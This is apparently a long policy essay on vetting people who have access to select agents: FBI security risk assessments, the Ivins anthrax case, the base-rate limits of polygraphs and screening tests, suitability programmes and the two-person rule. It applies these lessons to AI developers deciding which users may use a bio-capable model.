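Refusal is automatic for all of these people. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Restricting access to select agents and toxins; security risk assessments*, in the version in force in August 2026, also lets officials refuse a person whom a federal agency reasonably suspects of terrorism, involvement with a violent organisation or working for a foreign power. They may also refuse anyone if public health and safety require it.

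The automatic rules take little account of individual circumstances. Whether a conviction disqualifies someone depends on the longest sentence the crime could carry, even if the judge imposed no prison time, and the conviction counts for life. Someone who has used marijuana in the past year can be ineligible even in a state where it is legal, according to the FBI's *Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group (BRAG) Security Risk Assessment (SRA) Overview* (2024).

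Applicants send the FBI a form and their fingerprints. Analysts then search criminal, immigration and military records, the no-fly list, some mental health records, and classified files on current investigations. Approval lasted five years in 2009 and now lasts three at most. Between renewals, the FBI gets an automatic notice when an approved person is arrested or, if foreign-born, has further dealings with the immigration system. In July 2024 it was monitoring 10,736 people in this way.

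Congress has made few changes to the list since 2002. It added the terrorist organisations in 2004, and in 2019 it fixed a drafting error described in the House Judiciary Committee's *Effective Prosecution of Possession of Biological Toxins and Agents Act of 2019* (2019). The health department had reorganised its regulations in 2005, but the criminal law still cited the old section numbers, so it left out ricin and some other agents. In 2018 a federal judge therefore dismissed a charge against a Georgia man who had been found with ricin in his car.

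### A rejection rate below one per cent

By 2009 the Federal Select Agent Program had processed 31,349 applications and rejected 192 of them, about 0.6%, according to the National Academies. Fifty-eight people appealed and 22 won. By July 2024 the FBI had completed 88,536 checks and classed 500 people as restricted, a similar rate of just under 0.6%. If the totals include renewals, as seems likely, the share of individuals refused is somewhat higher. In 2024 the program denied access to 18 people, when it had 8,902 active assessments.

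The NSABB took the low rejection rate as a sign that laboratories were already screening people well. It suggested that personnel departments turn unsuitable people away before the FBI sees them, or that the prospect of a check deters them from applying. That may be right, but the rate would also be low if the test were too lenient, or if hardly any dangerous people ever applied. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing how many high-risk people were in the pool. The National Academies committee pointed out that nobody knows this, and concluded that the figures could not show the process to be flawed. For the same reason, the figures cannot show that the process works.

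Knowing more about the 192 would only partly help, because having, or appearing to have, a disqualifying fact in their records does not mean any of them would have harmed anyone. Laboratories reported no thefts of select agents in 2024, but that is also inconclusive because they would not have noticed the loss of a trace amount.

Twenty-two of the rejected applicants, about one in nine, appealed successfully. In 2009 an applicant could appeal only to correct a factual error, so the government had probably refused these people because a record was wrong. Others with a mistake in their files may never have appealed. The National Academies committee wanted appeals to consider circumstances too, such as how long ago an offence took place. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ*, a person now has 180 days to appeal, must still state a factual basis, and remains restricted in the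 meantime. Anyone who builds a shared list of banned AI users should expect similar errors and plan for them.

### Whether the check would have excluded Ivins

Ivins would almost certainly have passed the check if it had existed before the anthrax letters. Its mental health rule applies only to people whom an authority has formally judged incompetent or dangerous, or has committed to an institution. The National Academies committee explained that people with depression or bipolar disorder remain eligible, as do those who voluntarily seek treatment or enter hospital. As far as is publicly known, nobody had committed Ivins before 2001, and his involuntary hospital stay came almost seven years after the letters. A records search would not have found his burglaries either.

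Ivins seems to have passed the check, since it became compulsory after the 2002 law and he kept his access to the Ames strain until November 2007. Officials could have used their wider power to protect public health if they had known what his therapists knew. An electronic search would not have revealed this, and finding out would have required the kind of repeated personal review that some laboratories now carry out.

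Congress could disqualify people who have voluntarily had psychiatric treatment, but this would probably do more harm than good. It would exclude many harmless scientists and give others a reason to avoid seeing a psychiatrist. It also might not catch many terrorists. A 2004 review by Borum, which the National Academies committee quotes, concluded that mental illness is no more common among imprisoned terrorists than in the general population.

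Background checks could also cover debt, because people in financial trouble may be open to bribery. Many spies during the late Cold War acted for money, but in a study of about 170 Americans who committed espionage between 1947 and 2007, only one of the spies since 1990 had done it for money alone. A credit check would need a cut-off, and the National Academies committee could not find a sensible one. Many graduate students owe large sums, and a scientist who has just arrived from abroad may have no credit history. The NSABB called credit checks "essentially meaningless" as a measure of vulnerability among people at such different stages of life.

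### Why predicting rare intentions fails

A more ambitious check would try to identify the few people who mean harm, whatever their records contain. US agencies have long used one such method, the polygraph, which records breathing, blood pressure and other bodily responses while a person answers questions. The theory is that lying produces a recognisable pattern.

Polygraphs work moderately well in investigations of a known event. The examiner can ask whether the person took a particular document, and people who have not trained to beat the test give themselves away more often than chance would predict. Screening is harder because the questions cover years of sometimes ambiguous behaviour, and the examiner must infer what the person might do in future. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) judged the evidence for security uses "scanty and scientifically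 weak". The National Academies' press release on the study, *Polygraph Testing Too Flawed for Security Screening* (2002), reported its conclusion that the government should not rely on the test to screen staff. The test may still deter bad applicants or frighten people into confessing, whether or not it works, as long as they believe it does.

The same study includes a worked example that would apply to any test for a rare trait. It assumes 10,000 government employees, of whom 10 are spies, and a polygraph with an accuracy index of 0.90, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. An examiner who sets the test to catch 8 of the spies also fails 1,598 loyal employees, so only about 1 in 200 people who fail is a spy.

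The examiner can require stronger evidence before failing someone, so that only about 40 loyal employees fail, but then 8 of the 10 spies pass. This version classifies more than 99.5% of the staff correctly, but passing everybody would classify 99.9% correctly. A single accuracy figure is therefore a poor measure of whether a screening test is useful.

If malicious people are rarer among trusted AI users than among the staff in the polygraph example, an equally accurate check will flag more innocent people for each malicious one it catches. Suppose, using invented numbers, that developers have approved 20,000 users, 2 of whom intend harm, and that a check catches 80% of malicious people and wrongly flags 5% of innocent ones. This check is better than the polygraph in the example, which had the same detection rate but flagged 16% of loyal staff.

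- **Expected true detections:** 2 × 0.80 = 1.6
- **Expected false positives:** 19,998 × 0.05 ≈ 1,000
- **Chance that a flagged user is malicious:** 1.6 ÷ 1,001.5 ≈ 0.16%, or about one in 630

A flagged user is 16 times as likely to be malicious as a user picked at random, but the starting risk is one in 10,000, so the flagged user's risk is still only about 16 in 10,000. If the check catches or misses each of the two malicious users independently, the chance that at least one gets through is 36%.

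Even with 20 malicious users instead of 2, the check would flag more than 60 innocent people for each malicious one. For half of the flagged users to be malicious in the original example, the check could wrongly flag only about one innocent person in 12,500, and no known test of character has an error rate close to that low.

A developer could use the first check only to decide whom to examine more closely. If a second check were equally accurate and its errors were unrelated to those of the first, it would reduce the number of innocent users flagged from 1,000 to about 50. It would also lower the expected number of malicious users caught from 1.6 to 1.3.

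| Check | People checked | Malicious people caught | Innocent people flagged | People flagged for each one caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polygraph, sensitive setting | 10,000, with 10 spies | 8 | 1,598 | About 200 |
| Polygraph, strict setting | 10,000, with 10 spies | 2 | 40 | 21 |
| AI users, first check | 20,000, with 2 malicious | 1.6 expected | About 1,000 | About 630 |
| AI users, second check | The 1,000 or so flagged | 1.3 expected | About 50 | About 40 |

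Two-stage screening is a reasonable design, but the last row is optimistic. Two checks on the same person often draw on the same records and references, so a malicious scientist with a clean record would tend to pass both. Investigating 1,000 people properly would also take a lot of work, and a developer in a hurry might refuse them all, in which case one in twenty honest users would lose access to the model.

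False alarms can also do harm that is harder to see. Experts on personnel screening have long worried that people who find a process unfair may become resentful, and resentment is one of the things screening should prevent. The National Academies committee found no clear evidence that this happens. It also warned that a test can lead managers to relax other precautions because they think they have already dealt with the threat.

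### Identity, purpose and intent

Developers who vet users may try to establish who someone is, whether they have a legitimate reason for access, and whether they are likely to misuse it. The US system for select agents separates these tasks in a similar way. Fingerprints help to establish identity, the laboratory decides who has a legitimate need for an agent, and the FBI looks for disqualifying facts, but none of these steps measures intent directly.

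An identity check blocks impostors but not insiders, and it makes it harder for someone who has lost access to return under another name. Evidence that impostors are a real threat includes Harris, who invented his laboratory, and the 11 cases in Carus's catalogue in which perpetrators got an agent from a legitimate supplier. Nobody appears to have measured how many impostors these checks turn away. The checks only work if a developer can verify who someone is, but this is possible for most model users because they have passports, as well as employers and colleagues whom the developer can contact.

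The base-rate problem is also much milder for identity checks, because they test a present fact, such as whether a virologist works at a named institute, and false alarms are easy to resolve. An applicant who fails the check because of a misspelt name or an old address can send another document, whereas a scientist whom a test has marked as a future attacker has no document that could prove otherwise.

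A user's purpose is harder to prove than their identity, but a developer can check part of it and refuse anyone who has no grant, approved protocol or supervisor. This blocks people with no plausible use for the model, including some whose identity is genuine. It would fail against the Rajneeshees, whose laboratory had an ordinary use for the bacteria it bought, and against any scientist with a real project and a second, secret one. A declared purpose also restricts the use of a model less tightly than the use of a pathogen. A laboratory can approve work with one strain, while a biologist may ask a model hundreds of questions in a week, many of them only loosely related to the grant.

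Checks that predicted intent would prevent the most worrying kind of misuse, by a qualified person who gives their real identity and has a good reason for access. However, the evidence that checks can predict intent is weaker than the evidence for their other uses. The NSABB found little to suggest that the additional assessments used in weapons programmes would identify an insider. AI companies also cannot search the FBI's classified files or see sealed court records. They could copy the list of disqualifying facts, but would have to rely on commercial databases or the applicant's word for many of them.

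Developers should therefore put most of their effort at the approval stage into checking applicants' identity and purpose. They can still refuse people who have a relevant conviction or are on a sanctions list, as Feldman and colleagues propose. Such a rule costs little, is easy to explain, and spares the developer the embarrassment of approving a known offender, but it excludes only people who have already been caught.

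### People outside national databases

The FBI will check only people who are in the United States legally. The only foreign police and court records its 2024 overview lists as sources are Canadian. A clean result therefore means less for a researcher who moved to the country last year than for one who grew up there. The NSABB acknowledged in 2009 that information about foreign-born applicants could be hard to get, and urged the government to check them just as rigorously without slowing recruitment.

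OpenAI now accepts organisations from around the world for its biology model, so this difficulty is much greater for AI than for US laboratories. A developer can verify a passport from almost anywhere but cannot run a comparable criminal check in every country. Some governments would not share their records, and a few might give their own agents clean certificates. Refusing everyone from certain countries, as US law largely does for nationals of states on the terrorism list, is simple, but the developer learns nothing about the individual. Developers can confirm an applicant's job and project across borders by asking people who know the applicant, provided the institution is honest.

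Independent researchers have no employer to confirm their work, even though their governments may know all about them. Feldman and colleagues would let institutions sponsor these researchers, and they regard a refusal to sponsor someone as a sign of risk. It would be a weak sign, because a university might decline simply to avoid the paperwork or liability. A developer would do better to treat a refusal as missing information and offer another way to apply, such as an interview and references from two established scientists.

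### Vetting an organisation without vetting its staff

A developer that approves a company knows almost nothing about the technician who will use the model there six months later. Under the Select Agent Program, a laboratory may not give anyone access to an agent until the government has approved that person by name. Feldman and colleagues nevertheless describe the programme as a hybrid in which laboratories make the individual decisions, and they cite it as part of their defence of relying on institutions. The programme's application form has categories for cleaners, maintenance workers and IT staff as well as scientists, because access includes being able to get hold of an agent, even without working with it. The FBI also checks private laboratories themselves and the people who own or control them.

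An equivalent rule for AI would cover everyone who can log in to the model or grant access to it, including administrators who never query it. At a minimum, the organisation could give the developer a list of named users and confirm each one's identity and role. The developer could then trace each request to a known person and notice if someone it had banned appeared as a user at a different company, though these checks would not make any user more trustworthy.

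Feldman and colleagues concede that a well-resourced state could set up a front organisation, and that no system of access control fully solves the problem of a malicious person with a genuine post. Checking who owns a company, as banks do, should expose some fronts, but it would not detect a loyal scientist whom a state had placed in a respectable university.

For the riskiest models, Feldman and colleagues suggest that a federal body could vet individual researchers, though they consider this the hardest option to implement. The vetting would use records that companies cannot see. The current statute authorises the FBI's searches only for access to select agents, so Congress would probably have to extend it. The vetting would also have all the limits of the existing check, including its failure to flag people like Ivins.

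Laboratories already have a way to avoid vetting the same person repeatedly. In 2015 a committee of the National Science and Technology Council recommended that scientists be able to move between laboratories without waiting for a new assessment. A laboratory can now have the government confirm a person's approval to another registered laboratory for a set period. If the person's access ends, the responsible official at the first laboratory must tell the second immediately. AI developers could share confirmed identities and affiliations on the same terms, which would save honest users from proving the same facts to each company. The duty to report that someone's access has ended is the more valuable part, since a scientist who leaves a university in disgrace may otherwise keep using its name and its model account for months.

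## Judging whether a person should keep access

The FBI's check would miss a scientist who has started drinking heavily, talks about getting even with a former supervisor and works alone at night for no stated reason. None of this is a crime, so no database records it. In a suitability assessment, an institution tries to notice such behaviour and act on it, both before granting access and repeatedly while the person has it.

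The FBI's analysts work from a fixed list and have little discretion, whereas an assessor can overlook an old offence after ten years of good conduct or act on a worry about someone with a spotless record. However, two careful assessors may disagree about the same person, and a prejudiced assessor can do serious harm.

The Federal Experts Security Advisory Panel's *Recommendations Concerning the Select Agent Program* (2010), written by specialists from 15 federal departments and agencies, defines suitability for access as being reliable, loyal and honest, having sound judgement, and being free from mental instability, conflicting allegiances and the "potential for coercion". Hardly anyone with a family is free from the potential for coercion, and most of the other conditions are matters of degree.

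### How a military reliability programme works

The US military's personnel reliability programme is the most thorough version of suitability assessment. Under *Army Regulation 50–6*, which covers chemical agents, a certifying official decides whether each person may work in a listed post. The official is normally a commander or manager in the same organisation, and a more senior reviewing official oversees the process.

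Screening starts with an interview, in which the candidate learns what the programme demands and answers questions about anything that might disqualify them. Staff then check the candidate's personnel and security files for a current, favourable background investigation. A designated doctor evaluates the candidate's health, and the candidate takes a drug test. The certifying official weighs all the results, decides whether to certify the candidate and, if so, briefs them on their duties. The Army's programme for biological agents follows nearly the same order, and one form records a person's screening, certification and eventual removal.

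Some findings disqualify a candidate automatically, while others are left to the official's judgement. In the biological programme, the grounds for concern include suicide threats and medical conditions that affect concentration or judgement. A condition that prevents someone from wearing protective equipment also counts, so a person can lose access without anyone doubting their character. Concealing relevant information is another ground for concern. This is one of the programme's better rules, because an official can act on the concealment without having to predict what the person will do.

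Certified people remain under review. The NSABB found that such programmes typically include annual physical examinations, random drug tests, repeated psychological evaluations and new reviews of medical records and medicines. Staff must report their own problems and their colleagues', and supervisors watch for changes. If a doubt arises about someone, the certifying official can suspend that person's duties while it is investigated. A scientist taking a medicine that causes drowsiness might be back at work in a week, but someone who has a lasting problem, or has lied about one, may be removed permanently.

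Even a formal programme depends on somebody acting. Ivins kept his access for years after the Army adopted its biosurety programme, although the criminal investigation may explain part of the delay in removing him. His case is poor evidence that more procedures would have ended his access.

### What Tier 1 laboratories have to do

In July 2010 President Obama ordered the government to identify the most dangerous select agents and set standards for the people with access to them. That November the Federal Experts Security Advisory Panel recommended that laboratories holding these agents assess people before and during access. It also wanted compulsory credit checks, if the law allowed them, to see whether people handled their debts responsibly. It declined to recommend a behavioural test until there was evidence that one worked for this purpose.

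The Federal Register's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review* (2012) contains the rule that followed that October and the regulators' answers to public comments. Their draft had required laboratories to ensure that people with access were "trustworthy" and behaved in ways that upheld public health, security and the integrity of science. The wording closely resembles a goal that the NSABB set for research institutions in 2009. Some commenters objected that the requirement was too subjective to enforce. Others feared that the new duties would conflict with privacy laws or union contracts.

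The regulators dropped the standard, so the rule requires laboratories to have a process for assessing suitability but does not define a suitable person. They argued that broad wording would let very different institutions find their own methods, and they expected that many laboratories were already assessing suitability. If they were right, the rule mainly made laboratories write down their existing practice.

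These duties remain in force. According to the August 2026 text in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, a Tier 1 laboratory's security plan must describe how it assesses people before access and monitors them afterwards. The plan must include ways for people to report problems in themselves and their colleagues, and training in how to do so. The laboratory must also hold a yearly briefing on insider threats and enrol everyone with Tier 1 access in an occupational health programme. The Agriculture Department's rule, the eCFR's *§ 121.11 Security*, imposes the same suitability duties. Only people with unescorted access to smallpox virus need a Top Secret clearance.

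The Federal Select Agent Program's *Suitability Assessment Program Guidance* (2012, last revised June 2022) gives laboratories more detailed advice. It recommends a "whole person" assessment, which weighs good and bad information together. An assessor might look at where someone has lived and worked, confirm their degrees, and ask whether a former employer would rehire them. For a past arrest, the assessor would consider how serious it was, how long ago it happened, and whether the person was honest about it.

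| | Army reliability programme | Tier 1 laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Certifying official | The official responsible for the laboratory's compliance |
| Medical review | Part of certification | Occupational health programme required; using it to judge suitability is optional |
| Drug test | Part of screening | Optional |
| Reports about oneself and colleagues | Required | Required |

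For applicants who will supervise others, the guidance suggests looking at complaints, staff turnover and what employees said in exit interviews. This is good advice, since it is easier for a laboratory head to charm an interviewer than to charm a series of former staff.

Culp complained in 2013 that the guidance described process at length but gave little advice, and much of his criticism still applies. The current version lists warning signs without explaining how much weight to give each. It also keeps the three examples of insiders that he criticised: an infiltrator, a victim of coercion, and someone who changes after a major life event. Ivins, if he was guilty, fits none of these, because his obsessions went back decades. A laboratory that relied on the examples might look for a recent crisis and miss a long-standing problem.

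Culp was also right to question the removal of the draft rule's requirement that the officials responsible for compliance have suitable training or expertise. Regulators dropped it because suitable backgrounds were too varied to define, and chose to judge the officials by how well they carried out the rules. But serious insider cases are so rare that an official who is bad at spotting them could look successful for an entire career.

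### Medical records or a culture of trust

The Expert Behavioral Analysis Panel, which blamed the Army for not reading Ivins's psychiatric files, wanted institutions to use medical records broadly. Two reports published in 2009, before the panel published any conclusions, had favoured training, good management and support for staff.

The NSABB identified the qualities it wanted in people with access, such as emotional stability, a good attitude to safety and no history of scientific misconduct, then looked for ways to measure them. Some were extremely hard to measure objectively, and it was unclear whether people with these qualities were any less likely to become insider threats. The board also found no objective way to turn assessment results into a judgement of reliability.

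The board's members argued at length about psychological testing. A set of tests can often detect major mental illness, but the board thought that identifying malicious intent was extremely difficult, if not impossible. It considered medical examinations useful for safety, such as for checking that someone can work in a respirator, but found no evidence that they protect against insiders.

The National Academies committee examined integrity tests, which ask people about their honesty and past conduct. These tests predict ordinary misconduct such as theft from an employer, but no research had linked the scores to betrayals that threaten national security. The committee doubted that the tests would predict such betrayals, since someone willing to steal equipment might still refuse to steal a pathogen for terrorists. It also worried that false positives could exclude good people. Only a few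 scientists may be qualified for a senior post, and a failed test could damage an innocent person's reputation throughout a small field.

Both groups therefore relied on people who work together. They wanted laboratory heads who know their staff well, confidential ways to raise a concern, and help for anyone in difficulty. The NSABB expected institutions to strengthen this culture without spending much money or disrupting research.

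Culp replied that the two groups had demanded strong evidence for intrusive checks but offered very little for their own remedy. This criticism is largely fair for the NSABB, which relied on the opinions of people it had consulted. The National Academies committee had more evidence, including studies of insiders and of organisations such as airlines and nuclear power plants, where mistakes can be catastrophic. But it had no study that measured whether a culture of trust prevents the theft of pathogens.

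He also suggested that scientists naturally favoured a system in which they policed themselves. The NSABB's working group included prominent microbiologists, but also a retired Air Force general, a retired admiral and a retired judge. A bigger weakness was that the board had not been briefed on the anthrax investigation's findings about personnel reliability, so it recommended engaged leadership without knowing how badly Ivins's managers had used the information they had.

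Culp's other main argument was that nuclear workers accept much closer scrutiny than most microbiologists. He cited a 2009 finding by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, that staff in the nuclear weapons complex widely accept "extremely intrusive monitoring". Some microbiologists already worked under similar rules. Army microbiologists took random drug tests, and those at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory had annual psychological assessments. Culp asked why university scientists doing equally risky work should be exempt.

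The comparison with nuclear workers weakens the claim that strict checks would drive scientists away, for which Culp found hardly any evidence. The claim could still be true, because people who could not tolerate the monitoring may have left nuclear work or never applied. Microbiologists also have more alternatives than nuclear physicists, since they can switch to an unregulated organism. Workers' acceptance of a check also does not show that it catches anyone.

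Culp thought that both groups had paid too little attention to the possible scale of an attack. Would they have given the same advice if an insider had killed 5,000 people instead of five? A simple rule helps to answer this. Suppose *p* is the chance that a person will cause a disaster, *H* is the harm the disaster would do, and *C* is the cost of excluding the person. Exclusion makes sense when:

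*p* × *H* > *C*

A larger *H* justifies excluding people at a lower *p*, so Culp is right that a laboratory with a highly contagious virus should accept more false alarms. But a larger *H* doesn't make a test better at estimating *p*. If the test barely separates dangerous people from harmless ones, the higher stakes are a better reason to give fewer people access than to test them all.

Reading everyone's medical records could also discourage treatment, a danger that Culp's article does not discuss. A depressed scientist who expects an employer to see the file may stop seeing a therapist or tell the therapist less, which would leave the laboratory with a sicker employee and less information. The National Academies committee noted that industry normally lets people return to safety-sensitive jobs after treatment, partly to reassure them that getting help will not end their careers.

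Ivins's case gives some support to both views. He told his psychiatrists about his burglaries even though he had repeatedly signed waivers, so the possibility of disclosure did not silence him. But the Army had never used the waivers, and he might have been more guarded if it had. It is plausible that some scientists would avoid treatment, but neither 2009 report estimated how many.

The best compromise would be to open medical files only for a specific reason, such as an evasive answer on a health form or a letter from a therapist. Ivins had given the Army several such reasons by 2001. A doctor bound by confidentiality could read the file and tell the laboratory only whether the person is fit to work and with what limits. This would miss people who show no outward sign of trouble, but staff would have less reason to avoid treatment.

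### What colleagues notice

Both sides of this dispute accept that laboratories need to know how their staff are behaving, and colleagues are often the first to see a change. The National Academies committee reviewed research on espionage, workplace violence and attacks in schools, and found that spontaneous acts were rare. Most people moved gradually from an idea to an act and gave signals along the way, which untrained colleagues were likely to miss.

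This evidence is encouraging, but like the panel's study of Ivins, it is limited by hindsight, because researchers usually start with people who have done harm. The Federal Select Agent Program's list of behaviour worth reporting includes withdrawal, frequent mistakes and unexplained absences, all of which are common in someone whose parent is dying. The NSABB expected most worrying behaviour to have a temporary personal cause like this.

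Other items on the list are more specific, such as threats, attempts to get friends into restricted areas, unauthorised work at night, and laboratory work that does not match the official project. A colleague can describe these without guessing at anyone's mental state, and a supervisor can check them. They deserve a prompt inquiry, while a colleague who seems withdrawn usually needs a conversation and perhaps some time off.

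Many people notice a problem and say nothing. Two experienced ombuds, officials who hear complaints confidentially, told the National Academies committee that people deciding whether to speak up consider whether the system is safe and credible, what they think of the local supervisor, and how much power they have. No single policy overcame all these obstacles. A review of reporting systems found that the best ones were simple and easy to reach, established the facts, responded quickly, and did not lead to punishment for the people who used them. The airline pilots' union runs its own reporting system, so pilots can raise concerns with someone other than their employer.

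Junior staff have the most to lose by reporting a colleague. The NSABB warned that students might hesitate to report a senior scientist, and wanted laboratories to tell them in advance whom to approach. Laboratories must now give staff the numbers of two government hotlines that take anonymous reports. An anonymous tip started the official inquiry into Suzuki.

People can also report themselves. The guidance encourages laboratories to let staff opt out of Tier 1 work temporarily, for example during a long illness. The laboratory need not tell the government about an opt-out, but if it terminates someone's access, it must report this immediately and give reasons. Some participants at the NSABB's public meeting in April 2009 had feared that reporting to the government would damage careers and trust, and the opt-out at least partly addresses that concern.

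Self-reporting may help people who are frightened or exhausted, though it will not stop someone determined to hide a problem. It is also one of the few controls that could protect a coerced insider. A scientist whose family has been threatened needs someone at work to tell, but will probably stay silent if the first result of telling is losing their job.

### Eight people named the wrong man

During the anthrax investigation, eight people gave the FBI Steven Hatfill's name. Investigators later cleared Hatfill, a former Army researcher, and in 2008 the government settled his lawsuit for about $5.8 million.

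Eight reports count as eight separate pieces of evidence only if the people who made them formed their suspicions independently. In a small profession, several people may have heard the same rumour or disliked the same man. The FBI was also looking for the culprit in a crime that had already happened, and acquaintances asked to suggest one may pick whoever seems strangest.

Colleagues can also overlook a dangerous person. According to Culp, the Expert Behavioral Analysis Panel concluded that Ivins had "cultivated a persona of benign eccentricity" that hid his obsessions. If the FBI was right about Ivins, people in the field thought the guilty man was a harmless eccentric while they suspected an innocent man who stood out.

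A report about a colleague should prompt an inquiry but never be enough to decide its outcome. The laboratory can pause access while it checks facts that don't depend on anyone's opinion, such as whether the person was in the building. The Federal Experts Security Advisory Panel wanted people who report colleagues to be protected from reprisal, and those they accuse to have a chance to answer. The current guidance only suggests that laboratories consider an appeals process. Anyone the FBI refuses has a right to appeal, so someone who loses access because of a colleague's impression should have that right too.

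### Whether a developer could do the same

Suitability assessment addresses a risk that identity checks don't, which is that an honest applicant becomes dangerous after approval. There is little evidence that it works. Warning signs are common before insider attacks, but nobody has shown how many attacks a formal programme prevents. Assessment also requires someone to see the person often enough to notice a change, a condition that laboratories usually meet and AI developers usually don't.

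A developer sees a user's requests and account details, but its staff may never have met the user. A virologist in a personal crisis may ask the same questions about protein structure as before. The developer also does not know what is normal for that person, so it might mistake a blunt manner or a sudden interest in a new subject for a sign of trouble.

The company should not ask users about their mental health or require a psychological test. Users could lie, and the tests are bad at finding malicious people even when a professional gives them in person. A technology company would also end up holding sensitive medical information on thousands of scientists.

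Remote work weakens the control further. People who handle pathogens have to come to a laboratory, where others see them at work. A computational biologist can use a model from home for weeks and meet colleagues only on video calls, so even an attentive supervisor may know little about how that person is coping.

### Leaving the judgement to the employer

Employers are better placed than developers to assess most users, and OpenAI's mainline terms already make them partly responsible for this by requiring insider risk controls. But OpenAI's examples of these controls don't include assessing whether a person is suitable before giving them access, or continuing to assess whether they should keep it.

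Pathogen laboratories offer a precedent for sharing this work. When a visitor comes for a short training with a Tier 1 agent, the host laboratory can rely on checks by the visitor's home institution. The host must confirm that the institution carried out the checks, help complete any that are missing, and document the arrangement. It can refuse access if it cannot verify the visitor's status. During the visit, it can have an instructor watch the work and keep the visitor away from storage freezers.

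A developer could adopt much the same arrangement. The employer would confirm that it had assessed each named user and would continue to do so. If it suspended someone for any reason related to trust or fitness, it would tell the developer that day, and the developer would switch off the account. The developer needs to know about the suspension, but not whether the cause was a breakdown, a drinking problem or a dispute with a supervisor. Keeping the reason private would also make employers and users less afraid of a temporary pause.

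This would be easiest where the user already works with Tier 1 agents, because the laboratory must assess that person anyway and could add access to a bio-capable model to the same review. A software company or a small university department would have to create a review process. The NSABB found that most universities lacked the staff and systems to run psychological testing or handle the legal questions it raises, so a developer that required a military programme would have mostly military and government customers.

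Lighter requirements would suit most users. The employer could contact former supervisors before granting access, confirm each year that the person still needs the model, and tell everyone on the project whom to approach with a concern. People should be able to pause their access without telling the developer why. None of these measures has been shown to stop an insider, but they would take little time or money and harm few innocent people.

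Employers have reasons to ignore warning signs about their staff, such as dependence on one brilliant scientist or fear of losing access to the AI. Developers should therefore treat an early report as a sign that the system is working, and penalize only employers that conceal what they know.

The arrangement is weakest when someone has to judge whether they should keep their own access, as when the head of an academic laboratory manages its access to GPT-Rosalind. The National Academies committee noted that scientists usually come to lead laboratories through their research and often get no training in management. Nobody who works for them is well placed to take their access away. The university should assess the head separately, and students should be able to report concerns to someone outside the laboratory.

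### The researcher who works alone

A researcher with no employer has no supervisor to assess them and perhaps no colleague who sees them regularly. References can help when access is first granted, but a scientist who wrote one may know nothing about the researcher's life several months later.

Feldman and colleagues propose sponsorship by an institution, which would solve this only if someone there works with the researcher. A sponsor who just signs a form once a year learns very little about the person. A developer could ask the sponsor to hold regular project meetings and to report if the researcher stops attending. Missed meetings would be weak evidence of danger, but a reasonable cause to pause access until someone has spoken to the researcher.

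If a researcher has no such sponsor, the developer can give them less to misuse, much as a host laboratory keeps a visiting trainee out of the freezers. It should not claim to have assessed their suitability. Access could cover one described project, end when the project does, and keep the restrictions on the most dangerous agents. These limits would frustrate some honest independent scientists, particularly those who study the restricted agents, but they could still apply for wider access through an institution willing to work with them.

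## The two-person rule

Anyone who assesses people will sometimes trust the wrong one. The two-person rule limits the damage by letting no one, however well they did in their assessment, work with a controlled item unless a second qualified person is present or has agreed.

The strictest version of the rule keeps two people in the room for as long as the work lasts. A two-key system, such as a freezer with two locks, requires both people only when someone opens it. In a two-approval system, such as two managers signing a large payment, the second person can be somewhere else and may never see the work. Video monitoring replaces the second person in the room with someone who watches on a screen, perhaps days later.

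The US military developed the two-person rule for nuclear weapons during the Cold War, so that no single officer could tamper with a weapon or fire it. In a Minuteman missile control centre, two officers must turn their keys together, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. The rule suits a launch because a launch is brief and follows a written procedure, so a partner can easily tell if something is wrong. This can be harder to tell in a laboratory, where an experiment can last all day and change course several times.

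The rule assumes that the second person is present, understands the work, is independent of the first person and will object if something looks wrong. The last two assumptions have failed in practice. In CISAC's *Insider Threats* (2017), a panel discussion at Stanford, Scott Sagan described how two of Indira Gandhi's bodyguards arranged to be on duty together in 1984 and shot her once they were alone with her. His colleague Matthew Bunn cited a study of thefts from heavily guarded sites, in which cases with several insiders were more common than cases with one.

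Collusion is probably a smaller problem in pathogen laboratories. Thieves can share diamonds, but someone who wants to poison a former lover has little reason to recruit a partner, and most known laboratory poisoners acted alone. Reluctance to object is more worrying. Bunn spoke to a worker at Y-12, a US uranium plant, who had reported a colleague for acting strangely. The plant took the colleague off sensitive work for a couple of weeks, and the boss complained that the report had put the team behind schedule. Bunn doubted that the worker would ever report anyone again.

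### What the official panels advised

After the FBI accused Ivins in 2008, several official groups looked again at laboratory insiders. The Defense Science Board's *Department of Defense Biological Safety and Security Program* (2009) examined the two-person rule most closely. Its task force spent six weeks visiting military, government, university and commercial laboratories or hearing from their staff. The task force described the rule as the typical answer to the threat of theft and found that most laboratories also had some cameras, but it judged that neither was effective as then used.

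The task force thought a companion would very probably notice someone preparing an agent for use as a weapon. But even a completely honest companion probably would not notice the theft of a small sample, because laboratories are cramped, nobody can watch a colleague's hands for hours, and the person being watched can see when the observer looks away. The rule also took a lot of staff time. To cover every procedure, a laboratory might need as many as four people available for each one, and the observer would get little other work done.

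The task force preferred cameras because a thief cannot tell when someone is watching. It wanted supervisors to spot-check the recordings and laboratories to keep them for longer than the usual 30 to 45 days. The comparison was uneven, because the task force compared an improved camera system with the two-person rule as it already worked. It also thought cameras were unlikely to catch a theft. Its preference rests only on the judgement of experienced people, since it had no quantitative measures and did not observe daily practice.

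It was also sceptical about using the rule for shipments. It thought the military did well to let its parcels get "lost in the crowd" of ordinary freight, and that adding a second person might make things worse. A separate federal working group's report, the Department of Health and Human Services' *Strengthening the Biosecurity of the United States* (2009), gives some support to this view. The group found only one confirmed loss of a select agent shipment in twenty years, and that loss involved no crime.

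NSABB heard similar complaints at its public meeting in April 2009. People from institutions that had tried some form of the rule said it took a lot of resources, and others pointed out that small laboratories might not have enough staff. In a June 2011 draft, NSABB suggested using the rule for riskier jobs, such as training newcomers, working with animals or taking inventory, and accepted that video could provide the "second set of eyes". It opposed any federal requirement and wanted each institution to assess the risks first. The final version, *Guidance for Enhancing Personnel Reliability and Strengthening the Culture of Responsibility* (2011), kept the rule as a local option, according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center.

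The Federal Experts Security Advisory Panel asked Tier 1 laboratories to show a reasonable probability of detecting unauthorised acts by people with authorised access. It did not mention the two-person rule or specify any other method. A laboratory could use companions, cameras or something else, though it would be hard to prove that any of these met the standard.

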